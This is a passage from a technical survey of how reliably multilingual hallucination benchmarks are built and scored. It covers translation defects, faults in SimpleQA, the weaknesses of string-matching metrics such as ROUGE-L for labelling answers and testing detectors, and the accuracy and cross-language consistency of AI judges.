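Yeom and colleagues describe most of the defects as mistranslated or corrupted options, such as fractions that had become dates. Spreadsheet programs often turn a fraction like 3/4 into a date, so some of the damage may have happened after a correct translation. A reviewer who checked only the translator's text would have missed that damage, so reviewers need to check the file that other researchers will download.

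The defects probably lower scores, too. Ten small and mid-sized models averaged 19.8 points higher on the English questions than on the Hindi ones, and Yeom and colleagues treat that gap as an upper limit on the effect of language. Suppose 10 of 24 Hindi items and 2 of 24 English ones are defective, and a defect reduces a model from 62% accuracy to guessing at 25%. The extra defects would cost it

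(8/24) × (0.62 − 0.25) ≈ 0.12

or 12 points, more than half the gap. Many defects will do less harm than that, and 24 items per language is a very small sample, so the true cost could be much lower.

Global-MMLU takes its Chinese, Japanese and Korean text from MMMLU and probably has the same problems. This may be one reason its Chinese rankings matched users' votes barely better than the rankings from a machine-translated MMLU did.

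The audit also covered two sets of short factual questions, which are closer to hallucination benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 translated one set from the trivia test TriviaQA, and wrote and translated the other, about local history, geography and culture. The reviewers found one major defect in 144 items from each set, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. That is much better than the professional translation of MMLU, but it isn't a fair comparison of machine and human translation, because the authors had already checked both factual sets before the audit and short questions have fewer parts that can go wrong.

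### SimpleQA as an English comparison

An English benchmark also has faults, and reviewers of its translation need to know how many to expect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a check in which a third person answered 1,000 random questions from the set. Their answers differed from the stored ones in 5.6% of cases. OpenAI's staff read the disagreements and found that half were mistakes by the third person or the grader. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, came from real problems such as ambiguous questions and websites that contradicted each other.

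This is a good example of a sample used for measurement. The interval around 2.8% is about 2% to 4%, or very roughly 85 to 175 of the 4,326 questions. If OpenAI had not rechecked the disagreements, it would have reported twice the error rate. The method would still miss an error if all three people relied on the same mistaken web page, because they would agree on the wrong answer and nobody would look at it again.

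Haas and colleagues later found faults in SimpleQA that checking questions one at a time cannot reveal. The test has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Each could be correct, but together they make up 2.7% of the test. Almost a third of all the questions ask for a date. Requiring every question to have its own sources cut the set from 4,326 questions to 3,095, and removing near-duplicates cut it to 2,664.

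Haas and colleagues also found more questions with conflicting sources than the 3% estimate would suggest. Of the 1,218 questions left after further cuts, they removed 145 (12%) because the sources disagreed or pointed to a different number. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because several of the earlier steps had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a question with a wrong reference answer is very likely to be among those.

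A rough lower limit on the number of faulty questions is still possible. One of the earlier steps removed 30% of the questions because of website owners' rules about automated access, which are presumably unrelated to whether an answer is right. If 145 faulty questions remained after that step, there were probably at least 145/0.70 ≈ 207 before it, or 4.8% of the original set. That is above OpenAI's interval, but Haas and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard. For instance, they rejected numerical answers that differed from the sources by more than 5%.

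Removing the 145 faulty questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 56.5, and accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised it to 58.4. This gain of 4.4 points came entirely from repairing an English test that its developers had checked with some care.

A translated SimpleQA contains the faults of the English original plus any translation errors. If 3% of the questions are faulty in English and translation independently spoils 5%, the total is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or nearly 8%. Reviewers who only compare the Basque with the English will find the translation errors but miss the original faults, because a faithful translation of a wrong answer looks correct. They might catch both if they answered the Basque question themselves, using sources, before looking at the reference answer.

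## How reliable exact match and fuzzy match are

Even if reviewers have corrected every question and reference answer in a translated test, software still has to decide whether each model's reply matches the reference. Comparing the two as strings of characters or words takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but it ignores meaning, and the usual matching rules work best for short English answers.

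### The rules and their formulas

Most rules first normalise the model's answer and the reference, usually by converting both to lower case and removing punctuation and stray spaces. In this section, a is the normalised answer and r is the normalised reference.

Normalised exact match accepts the answer if a = r. If a benchmark stores several reference answers, a match with any of them is enough.

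Containment counts an answer a as correct if the reference answer r appears anywhere inside it, so a model can put other words around the right answer and still be marked correct. Malin and colleagues call this rule lexical match.

Token F1 measures how many words the two strings share. If a has n words, r has m words and they have c words in common, precision is c/n, recall is c/m, and

F1 = 2c / (n + m)

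ROUGE-L, a measure from research on summarisation, also takes word order into account. It replaces c with L, the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both strings in the same order, with or without other words in between:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

Edit similarity compares characters. Let d be the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Then

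edit similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer string)

The last three rules produce a score between 0 and 1, so someone also has to choose the lowest score that counts as right. The table shows how all five rules score two wrong answers and two right ones. The third and fourth examples come from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025).

| Reference | Model's answer | Right? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 and ROUGE-L | Edit similarity |
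|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 1913 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Helsinki | Helsingissä | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | No | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The years 1912 and 1913 differ in one of four characters, so their similarity is 0.75. "Helsingissä", the correct Finnish for "in Helsinki", changes the k to a g and adds three letters. That is four edits over eleven characters, so the similarity is only 0.64, and the changed consonant makes containment fail too. Any threshold low enough to accept the right city also accepts the wrong year. The two English examples have the same problem, because the wrong number of episodes scores higher than the right year of publication on both token F1 and edit similarity.

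Containment gets three of the four right. But it would also accept "1913, not 1912" for the reference "1912". Unless the software checks for whole words, it would accept "14" for the reference "4" too.

ROUGE-L and token F1 in effect limit how long a right answer can be. If an answer contains the whole reference, its ROUGE-L score is 2m / (n + m), which reaches a threshold t only if

n ≤ m(2 − t) / t

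With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, any answer of six or more words counts as wrong, even if it is correct. With a threshold of 0.5, any answer longer than three words counts as wrong.

Papers use "fuzzy match" for several of these rules. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) uses "fuzzy exact match" to mean containment. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a fuzzy match is a similarity ratio between two strings. "Lexical matching" is also ambiguous. Malin and colleagues use a similar term for containment alone, while the survey *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) uses it for all comparisons based on characters, words or word sequences. Whether the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* counts as correct depends on which meaning of "fuzzy match" a paper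 uses. For readers to interpret its scores, a paper therefore has to state its rule, its threshold, how it normalises text and whether it compares words or characters.

### How often the rules agree with people

Tomani and colleagues had people judge 200 answers from each of two English question sets, TriviaQA and SciQA, and compared those judgments with the results of two string-matching rules.

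| Share of answers accepted by | TriviaQA | SciQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.5% | 77.0% |
| Containment | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Exact match | 14.5% | 2.5% |

Exact match was unreliable here. It accepted only 29 of the TriviaQA answers, so it rejected at least 146 of the 175 that people judged correct. Tomani and colleagues also report an F1 score of 27.8%, based on ROUGE-L. Since 27.8% of 200 isn't a whole number of answers, this is probably an average score, which can't be compared with the shares in the table.

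On TriviaQA, containment accepted 170 answers and people accepted 175, but these similar totals don't prove that they accepted the same answers. If containment wrongly accepted y answers, it must have wrongly rejected y + 5. There were 25 wrong answers, so y could be anything from 0 to 25, and the total number of mistakes anything from 5 to 55. The same reasoning gives between 24 and 116 mistakes for SciQA. The upper limits are very unlikely, since every wrong answer would have to contain the reference, but Tomani and colleagues publish only totals, so the actual numbers of mistakes can't be determined.

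*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) reports how automatic scoring performed on individual answers. It describes HalluHunter, a system that generates factual questions from a database to find ones that models get wrong. Three annotators checked 500 answers to questions beginning with words such as "what" or "who", and judged 262 right and 238 wrong. The developers then scored the same answers with five automatic methods. The counts in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

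| Method | Wrong answers it accepted | Right answers it rejected | Accuracy it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | – | 52% |
| Shared words | 0 | 148 | 23% |
| Edit distance | 2 | 89 | 35% |
| Word embeddings | 21 | 81 | 40% |
| Sentence embeddings | 5 | 65 | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 82 | 0 | 69% |

The same 500 answers could therefore appear to be 23% or 69% correct, depending on the scorer. The two embedding methods, which compare numerical representations of meaning, each accepted 202 answers, but one made 102 mistakes and the other 70. Their totals alone don't show this difference in accuracy.

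The developers chose sentence embeddings to score answers. In the first round of their main experiment, nine models averaged 37.4% on questions of this kind. Judging by the sample, the method accepts about 75% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. If those rates also held in the main experiment, the true average was closer to 48%. This estimate uses the correction formula A = (R − f)/(s − f), where A is the true average, R is the measured average, s is the share of right answers accepted and f is the share of wrong answers accepted. Some of the apparent factual errors were therefore probably just differences in wording.

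In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, by hand. They found that more than half of the answers that failed to match the reference meant the same thing. The problem was worse for language models, because their answers are longer than those of older systems, which copied a phrase from a document. Matching with regular expressions, patterns that can allow for several wordings, was still too strict but ranked the systems in the same order as people did.

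Simpler matching can change how systems rank. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared lexical matching with human judgement for five systems. On Natural Questions, one system ranked last under lexical matching, with 50.7%, but third under human judgement, with 70.3%. The top two systems also swapped places. On TriviaQA, both methods produced the same ranking, and no system's two scores differed by more than 4.7 points. TriviaQA stores long lists of alternative names for its answers, which probably explains much of the difference between the datasets.

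Tuning the threshold doesn't make ROUGE-L reliable. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had an annotator label 900 English answers for factual correctness. Three small open models had each answered the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.81). The researchers then used part of the data to find the ROUGE-L threshold that best matched the human labels. When they tested it on the rest, the kappa between ROUGE-L and the human labels was only 0.35 to 0.47.

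The best ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07. At 0.07, an answer that contains a one-word reference can be 27 words long and still pass, so the rule does little more than check whether the two texts share a word, which is weak evidence that the answer is true. With Mistral 7B's answers, ROUGE-L missed 81 of the 153 hallucinations and wrongly flagged only 12 right answers. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, did about as badly.

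### What translation adds

All these results come from English. Janiak and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer as evidence that word overlap is also unreliable in multilingual settings, and that checking whether one text follows from another works better there. Several features of other languages make string matching harder.

Inflection affects names, which are the most common type of answer in MultiLoKo, the set of local questions in 31 languages. The harm depends on the language and the matching rule. In Basque, "in Bilbao" is *Bilbon*, which contains the city's Basque name, *Bilbo*, so exact match rejects it but containment accepts it. Finnish often changes the stem as well, so containment accepts *Helsinkiin* ("to Helsinki"), which keeps the stem, but rejects *Helsingissä* ("in Helsinki"), which doesn't. The translator can also cause errors by putting the inflected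 form in the answer key. If the key has *Helsingissä*, a model that answers *Helsinki* fails under both rules.

Many names are spelled differently in each language. The composer Tchaikovsky is *Tschaikowski* in German. Changing one spelling into the other takes three edits over twelve characters, which gives a similarity of 0.75, the same as between 1913 and 1912. If a machine translation leaves the English spelling in the answer key, a model that gives the correct German spelling will fail an exact match. A Russian reference in Cyrillic has no characters in common with the same name in Latin letters, so their similarity is zero.

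Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so software that splits text at spaces treats a whole phrase as one word, and token F1 becomes almost as strict as exact match. Comparing characters instead can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. If the reference answer is 東京 (Tokyo), the wrong answer 京都 (Kyoto) shares one of its two characters and gets an F1 of 0.50. The correct sentence 日本の首都は東京です ("Japan's capital is Tokyo") has ten characters and gets 2 × 2 / (10 + 2) = 0.33.

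Date and number formats vary by language. An English answer key may have the month before the day, while a Spanish reply will have the day first and "de" between the parts. Thailand counts years from the Buddhist era, so a Thai reply may correctly give 1912 as 2455. Arabic and Hindi texts sometimes use their own digits. Removing punctuation turns both "3,5" and "3.5" into "35", so they match, but a wrong answer of 35 then matches too. These differences matter for a translated SimpleQA because many of its questions are about dates.

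Losing accepted alternatives may do more damage than any of these problems. A good English set stores several forms of each answer, such as "UK", "Britain" and "United Kingdom". If a project translates only the main answer, the alternatives disappear. Translating the whole list is better, but the result may still lack a common local name or abbreviation, because the list was built from names English speakers use. Either way, the scorer rejects more right answers than it does in English.

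For MultiLoKo's local questions, Hupkes and Bogoychev had people write lists of accepted answers in each language. Reviewers checked that each list included variants such as "Dick Schoof" and "Prime Minister Dick Schoof". Two more people then answered each question and added their own wording if it meant the same, such as "four" for "4". A team translating an English test can copy this step without rewriting any questions.

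Models also phrase their answers differently in different languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev told models to give only the answer, such as a name or number, but the chat models often added words. In English, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually put "answer is" before the answer. In Japanese, where an incomplete sentence can sound impolite, models added the polite verb *desu*. The researchers wrote clean-up rules for both additions, but couldn't find a rule for the full sentences that models produced only in some languages.

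The results can be misleading, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores show. It scored 24 points higher on local questions in their original language than in English, while the next largest gap for any model was about 6 points. Much of Claude's gap came from the format of its English replies, which contained long passages of reasoning from which the software couldn't extract an answer. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Claude knew far more in Bengali or Thai than in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev left Claude out of the language comparison.

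They also tried containment and two overlap measures, BLEU and chrF, and found no new patterns. Their broad comparisons between models and languages may therefore be reliable even though many individual answers were scored wrongly.

### Why a failed match is not a hallucination

A failed string match shows only that the reply's text differs from the reference answer. If a benchmark counts every failed match as a hallucination, it will include several kinds of reply that state nothing false.

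Exact match counts refusals as wrong answers. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that chat models sometimes declined harmless questions, for example because the person asked about was under 18. Janiak and colleagues treat refusals as hallucinations. When they showed Llama 3.1 8B a few worked examples and gave it the 3,610 questions of NQ-Open, it refused 692. By their AI judge's count, it hallucinated on 70.8% of the questions, but it gave false answers to only about 52% and refused the rest.

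Matching is also unreliable for long correct answers. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) measured the word overlap between four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions and reference summaries. No model scored above 7.6% on BLEU-1, which measures overlap in single words. An open question can be answered in many ways, most of which share few words with any particular summary, so a low score doesn't mean that an answer is false.

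Exact match rejects a full sentence when the question asks only for a year, even if the year is correct. Hupkes and Bogoychev illustrate this problem with the reply "Francisco Franco was born in 1936", which is also false, since the Spanish dictator was born in 1892.

An answer can also match the reference and still contain a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators to mark an answer as hallucinated if any specific detail in it was false, even if the main answer was right. Containment can't detect such a detail, as the SwedishFacts answer about Sven-Göran Eriksson showed.

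### How string-based labels distort tests of detectors

A hallucination detector is software that estimates whether a model's answer is false, often from signs that the model is uncertain. To test a detector, researchers need answers labelled right or wrong, and many have used ROUGE-L to produce the labels. Valjakka and colleagues list four papers that did this with thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5, several times higher than the best thresholds Valjakka's team found.

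The usual measure of a hallucination detector is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three English question sets, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from an AI judge. The biggest change was for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model gave its own words. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, its AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels.

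They call this a drop of 45.9%, dividing the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting figure gives 31%. Since guessing scores 0.5, the most useful comparison is the detector's lead over guessing, which fell from 0.35 to 0.08.

The effect varied by model. When the models answered without worked examples, all six detectors scored lower on average under the judge's labels than under ROUGE-L's for Mistral, but three of the six scored slightly higher for Llama. ROUGE-L therefore doesn't always overestimate detectors, and the paper's claim that it does so systematically is too strong.

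Length explains much of the distortion. ROUGE-L rejects long answers even when they are right, so a detector that responds to length will predict the labels well without knowing anything about truth. An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 false ones, and half of each group are long. ROUGE-L labels all the false answers as hallucinations, but also the 30 long right ones. That makes 70 supposed hallucinations, 50 of them long, and 30 supposedly right answers, all short. A detector that flags every long answer has a true AUROC of 0.5. On these labels it gets

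50/70 + ½ × 20/70 ≈ 0.86

where the second term covers ties between short answers. A perfect detector flags the 40 false answers and nothing else, and gets

40/70 + ½ × 30/70 ≈ 0.79

The useless detector beats the perfect one.

Real data show the same tendency. Janiak and colleagues tried using only the length of Mistral's answers as a detector. Its average AUROC was 0.908 with ROUGE-L labels, higher than any of the six proper detectors, but 0.644 with the judge's labels. In another test, they repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which added no information. The AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

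The researchers' conclusions depend on the AI judge being better than ROUGE-L, so they had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. The published figures are consistent with a sample of 130 right answers and 70 hallucinations. Each method caught 67 of the hallucinations, but ROUGE-L also flagged 100 of the right answers, while the judge flagged 24. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither error rate applies to ordinary answers. The sample is still good evidence about which method to trust when they disagree.

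Newer detectors can have the same problem. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns what a model's uncertainty normally looks like when it isn't hallucinating. An "oracle", which could be a human expert or an AI judge, decides what counts as a hallucination. This lets the method work with any definition, but the detector also learns the oracle's mistakes. Its score depends partly on the highest uncertainty in the answer, which tends to be higher in longer answers, so labels that penalise length could make the detector look better than it is.

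In a translated test, labels can be worse in one language than another. Suppose the string rule is applied to the same 60 right and 40 false answers, and it rejects every false answer but also some right ones at random. If it rejects 10% of the right answers in English, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.93. If inflection and missing alternatives raise that to 50% in Finnish, the same detector gets 0.79. A researcher could easily mistake this drop, which comes entirely from the labels, for worse detection in Finnish.

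### Where string rules work well

String rules are reliable when there is only one acceptable way to write the answer. Malin and colleagues say exact match is often the best choice for yes-or-no questions. It suits multiple-choice questions for the same reason, including those in MMMLU, where the answer is an option letter. HalluHunter uses exact match for both types and instructs models to reply with a single word or letter and no explanation. Its developers report that this scoring is 100% accurate, which is fair for models that follow the instructions. Replies such as "The answer is B" still need a clean-up rule to extract the letter.

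Translating the option letters in a multiple-choice test can cause scoring errors. Russian tests often label their options А, Б, В and Г. The third letter looks like a Latin B but is a different character, so a scorer could reject a right answer or, if it converts look-alikes to Latin letters, treat the third option as the second. Keeping Latin letters in every language avoids this.

Exact match works well for numerical answers once software has extracted the number from the reply and converted digits, decimal signs and calendars to one standard. It is safer than edit similarity, which treats a year with one wrong digit as nearly right. If the question allows a margin of error, the software should compare the values instead of the characters.

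A string search also suits some faithfulness tests, in which the answer should appear in a given document. Răduță and colleagues at the software company FlowX.AI describe a system that extracts details such as invoice amounts and looks for each one in the source document. It tries an exact match, then a similar string, then a value near a label such as "Total:". An amount that appears nowhere in the document is a strong sign of hallucination. Their case study uses invented figures, so it doesn't show how often the method fails.

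For short free-text answers, developers can reduce scoring errors by showing models examples of the required format. Without examples, Mistral 7B scored 29.0% on TriviaQA under ROUGE-L and 64.8% under Janiak and colleagues' AI judge. With five short worked examples, it scored 53.8% and 69.7%. Its accuracy according to the judge hardly changed, but more of its correct answers were short enough to pass ROUGE-L. With examples, Llama's two scores were less than 6 points apart. In MultiLoKo, base models that saw five examples followed the format much better than chat models that saw none. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7% and the chat version 2.5%, probably more because of format than knowledge.

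Strict rules can also save work even when they aren't good enough to produce the final score. In the HalluHunter sample, edit distance accepted 175 answers, and only 2 of them were wrong. Developers could accept such matches automatically and send the other 325 answers, 89 of which were right, to a person or an AI judge. Before doing this in another language, they should check a sample of the accepted answers, especially names and dates, where a wrong answer can differ from the right one by a single character.

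## How reliable AI judges are across languages

An AI judge is a language model that grades a reply by its meaning instead of matching characters, as a string rule does. It receives the question, the reference answer, the tested model's reply and a page or two of instructions, and returns a grade. For SimpleQA and its cleaned version, the grade is correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Much of the instruction text consists of worked examples. One question in the prompt that Haas and colleagues use asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. "Sasha and malia obama" is correct because capitals and order don't matter. A reply is incorrect if it adds a third child called Susan or names only Malia. A reply that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted. Hedging is allowed if the reply eventually settles on one answer.

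A competent AI judge can handle most of the cases that string-matching rules get wrong. It can accept *Helsingissä* for Helsinki and the Thai year 2455 for 1912 without specific rules for Finnish grammar or the Buddhist calendar. Yeom and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore transliterations, accents, honorifics and grammatical particles. They also give it the English reference answer and any alternative English names, which partly makes up for alternatives lost in translation.

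AI judges can grade the same reply inconsistently, even in English. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge grade each reply ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Most of the variation came from extra information, approximate numbers and partial refusals. The original judge also marked a reply of 8,333 UN Volunteers incorrect because the reference was 8,282, so Haas and colleagues rewrote the reference to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

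### Agreement with people on TruthfulQA

Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested judges against human labels in five languages. In each language, people labelled 400 answers as truthful or not (100 questions, four models). The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels an answer "truthful". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If p_e is 50%, a kappa of 0.74 means they agree on 87% of answers, and a kappa of 0.60 means they agree on 80%.

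The best judge, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque. The table lists these figures alongside the average scores of the three instruction-tuned models that people graded. The human scores cover 100 questions, while the automatic scores cover all 817.

| Language | Judge's kappa with people | Truthful, according to people | Truthful, according to the judge | Multiple-choice score |
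|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 | 69% | 75% | 58% |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 68% | 73% | 59% |
| Catalan | 0.75 | 65% | 71% | 58% |
| Galician | 0.72 | 60% | 68% | 59% |
| Basque | 0.60 | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The multiple-choice score misses most of the differences between languages. It is about the same for Galician and English, although people rated the Galician answers 9 points less truthful. The gap between English and Basque was 21 points in the human ratings, 18 in the AI judge's ratings and 6 in the multiple-choice score. The judge's labels also matched the human labels much better than the multiple-choice results did.

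The judge gave higher scores than people did in every language. This may be partly because the 100 questions were harder than average and because the human graders also checked extra claims in long answers. The difference is largest in Basque, at 9 points, but the human score there has a margin of error of about 6 points, so this is weak evidence that the judge is more lenient in Basque than in other languages.

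A judge that works in English can do badly in other languages. One candidate, a Llama 2 7B trained only on English examples, had a kappa of 0.71 in English, nearly as good as the winner's, but only 0.20 in Basque. Training on machine-translated examples raised the Gemma judge's kappa in Basque from 0.48 to 0.60. The winner's figures are probably a little high, since Calvo Figueras and colleagues chose it from six candidates using the same human labels they used to score it.

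Two people labelling the same answers agreed with each other about as much as a person agreed with the judge, although that comparison used only 50 answers per language. Calvo Figueras and colleagues also trained a second judge from the Llama family to test whether judges give higher scores to models from their own family. Its scores for Llama and Gemma models were similar to the Gemma judge's.

### How "no comment" made Spanish look better than English

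A judge can label every answer correctly and still produce a misleading total, because "no comment" counts as truthful. In the human grading, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored higher in Spanish than in English because of such non-answers. The full test shows the same pattern, with truthfulness scores of 44.2% in English and 59.1% in Spanish. A separate judge rated 95.8% of the model's English answers as informative, but only 74.5% of its Spanish ones.

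Suppose the truthfulness judge passed every uninformative answer. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative is then

English: 44.2 − 4.2 = 40.0%

Spanish: 59.1 − 25.5 = 33.6%

The correction turns a 15-point lead for Spanish into a 6-point lead for English. Applied to the average of all six base models, it turns a 5-point lead for Spanish into a 7-point lead for English.

The original scores are still a fair count of false statements. The model said something false on 56% of the English questions and 41% of the Spanish ones, so it misled less often in Spanish. But this was because it said less, and the scores don't show that it knew more.

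The prompt may have encouraged the non-answers. It began with six example questions and answers, including one that asked for the square root of "banana" and was answered "I have no comment." Base models tend to imitate such examples, though that doesn't explain why they did so more in Spanish than in English. In Basque, they rarely declined to answer and repeated misconceptions, such as the claim that an earthworm cut in half becomes two earthworms.

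The informativeness judge agreed well with people on base models, with a kappa of 0.78, but the judges for instruction-tuned models agreed very poorly with people and often marked no answers as uninformative. With SimpleQA's three grades, a single judge can separate refusals from right answers.

### A judge that was too strict and too lenient

Yeom and colleagues provide the most detailed check of an AI judge across languages. They asked ten open models questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, and varied the language of the question and the requested language of the answer separately. The judge, M-Prometheus-14B, is an open model built for multilingual grading. It scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct.

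The five authors graded a sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores. After they excluded one model whose answers they had to regenerate, 972 answers remained, of which 37 were impossible to grade. The judge agreed with the authors on 80.3% of the rest (kappa 0.60), but this average doesn't show that its errors went in opposite directions.

| Test | Format | Agreement with reviewers | Judge's share of correct answers minus the reviewers' |
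|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA (local history, geography and culture) | Free text | 81.6% | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | Free text | 89.8% | −7.7 points |
| MMMLU | Multiple choice | 69.3% | +28.1 points |

The judge was too strict on free-text answers, by an amount that varied with the language. On LSQA, it marked the same share of answers correct as the reviewers did when the models had to answer in English or Korean. Its share was 1.9 points too low for Japanese, 7.5 for French, 11.3 for Chinese and 14.0 for Hindi. Each figure is based on about 50 answers and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the Hindi gap is probably real but the order of the languages is uncertain.

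Some of the strictness may come from how Yeom and colleagues converted scores into labels. They counted an answer as incorrect if it scored a 3 or if their software couldn't read the judgment. Such cases made up 11.4% of LSQA judgments when the requested language was Hindi and at most 7.3% for any other language. The reviewers marked 10 of the 13 sampled answers with a score of 3 as correct. Counting answers with unreadable judgments as incorrect was more accurate, since 32 of those 41 answers were wrong.

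The judge is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B, which was also one of the ten models tested. It graded that model's free-text answers more harshly than any other model's, rather than favouring them, and marked 20 percentage points fewer of them correct than the reviewers did. A judge's errors can therefore distort a ranking of models within one language as well as a comparison between languages.

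On multiple choice, the judge accepted 66.0% of answers and the reviewers accepted 37.9%. About 52% of answers chose the right option, but the reviewers also rejected answers with a wrong explanation, which accounts for about half of the gap. The rest is judge error, since the judge accepted 55 answers that chose the wrong option. Exact match on the option letter agreed with the reviewers' reading of the chosen option 98.1% of the time, and with their overall verdict 85.6% of the time.

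This leniency reduced the gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points by exact match to 3.8 points by the judge's labels. Translation defects probably explain part of the 19.8-point gap.

Equal leniency in both languages can't fully explain why the gap shrank from 19.8 points to 3.8. The counts in the human sample imply that the judge accepted about 93% of answers with the right option and 37% of those with the wrong one. If those rates were the same in both languages, they would multiply the true gap by 0.93 − 0.37 = 0.56, reducing 19.8 points to about 11. For the gap to fall to 3.8, the judge must have been more lenient on the Hindi questions than on the English ones.

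This problem was hard to see in an earlier pilot, where the judge had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on 1,440 multiple-choice answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge that accepts too many answers can have the same score as one that rejects too many.

M-Prometheus is a small model, and stronger judges can do much better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98% agreement with reviewers on MSQA showed.

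### Different verdicts on the same answer

Researchers can test a judge's consistency without new human labels by giving it the same question and answer in several languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models this way on five tasks covering 25 languages in total. They treated each language as a rater and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The average kappa was about 0.3, and verdicts agreed least with the English ones in languages with little training text. Larger models and models built for multilingual use were not reliably more consistent.

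These low kappas exaggerate the inconsistency in some cases. Every answer in the study was correct, so a good judge should say "correct" nearly every time, which makes chance agreement very high. On XQuAD, a reading comprehension test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, but the kappa formula implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. The highest kappa in the study, GPT-4o's 0.54 on summaries, corresponds to only 79% agreement. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa of 0.10 on school maths problems does reflect real inconsistency, because the model's verdicts matched about 59% of the time, barely more than chance would produce.

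Fu and Liu found that judges were more consistent when they had to explain their verdicts. They also recommend a majority vote among three open models. The vote was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but in yes-or-no grading it beat the best one on only two of the five tasks.

A follow-up study, *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), used a fairer mixture, in which about half of the answers were wrong. It reports that GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of answers correctly on a test of story endings, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29. Those two figures can't both describe its verdicts, because verdicts in two languages can differ only when one of them is wrong. A judge that is wrong 5.4% of the time must therefore give matching verdicts in two languages at least 89% of the time on average. With half of the answers wrong, kappa would be at least 0.78. The published value makes sense if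 Fu and Lu calculated it on whether each verdict was right. In that case, verdicts in two languages matched about 93% of the time, which is a much smaller problem than 0.29 suggests.

Their remedy has the judge translate an item into other languages, grade each version, and then reconsider after seeing its conflicting verdicts and reasons, for up to three rounds. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.9% on story endings and from 82.8% to 85.4% on XCOPA, the test of causes and effects. A simple vote across languages was much less safe, lowering a small Qwen judge's accuracy on XCOPA from 58.6% to 49.0%, about what guessing would give.

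Fu and Lu point out that a judge can also be perfectly consistent across languages and wrong in all of them. Consistency tests are therefore best used to find doubtful cases for a person to review.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Even an AI judge with perfect Icelandic would mark the country Turkey as a wrong answer if it trusted a mistranslated answer key that said *kalkúnn*, the bird. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how far judges trust a wrong reference by replacing the reference answers in four English question sets with wrong ones and asking 13 models to grade replies against them. A judge scored well if it accepted the reply that matched the wrong reference and rejected the factually correct reply.

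GPT-5 almost always followed the reference answers, scoring between 95.1% and 99.7%. A judge like this would report correct replies as hallucinations if the answer key were mistranslated. GPT-4o followed the references far less consistently. On science questions, its score fell from 98.5% with the right references to 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong ones, because it often relied on its own knowledge.

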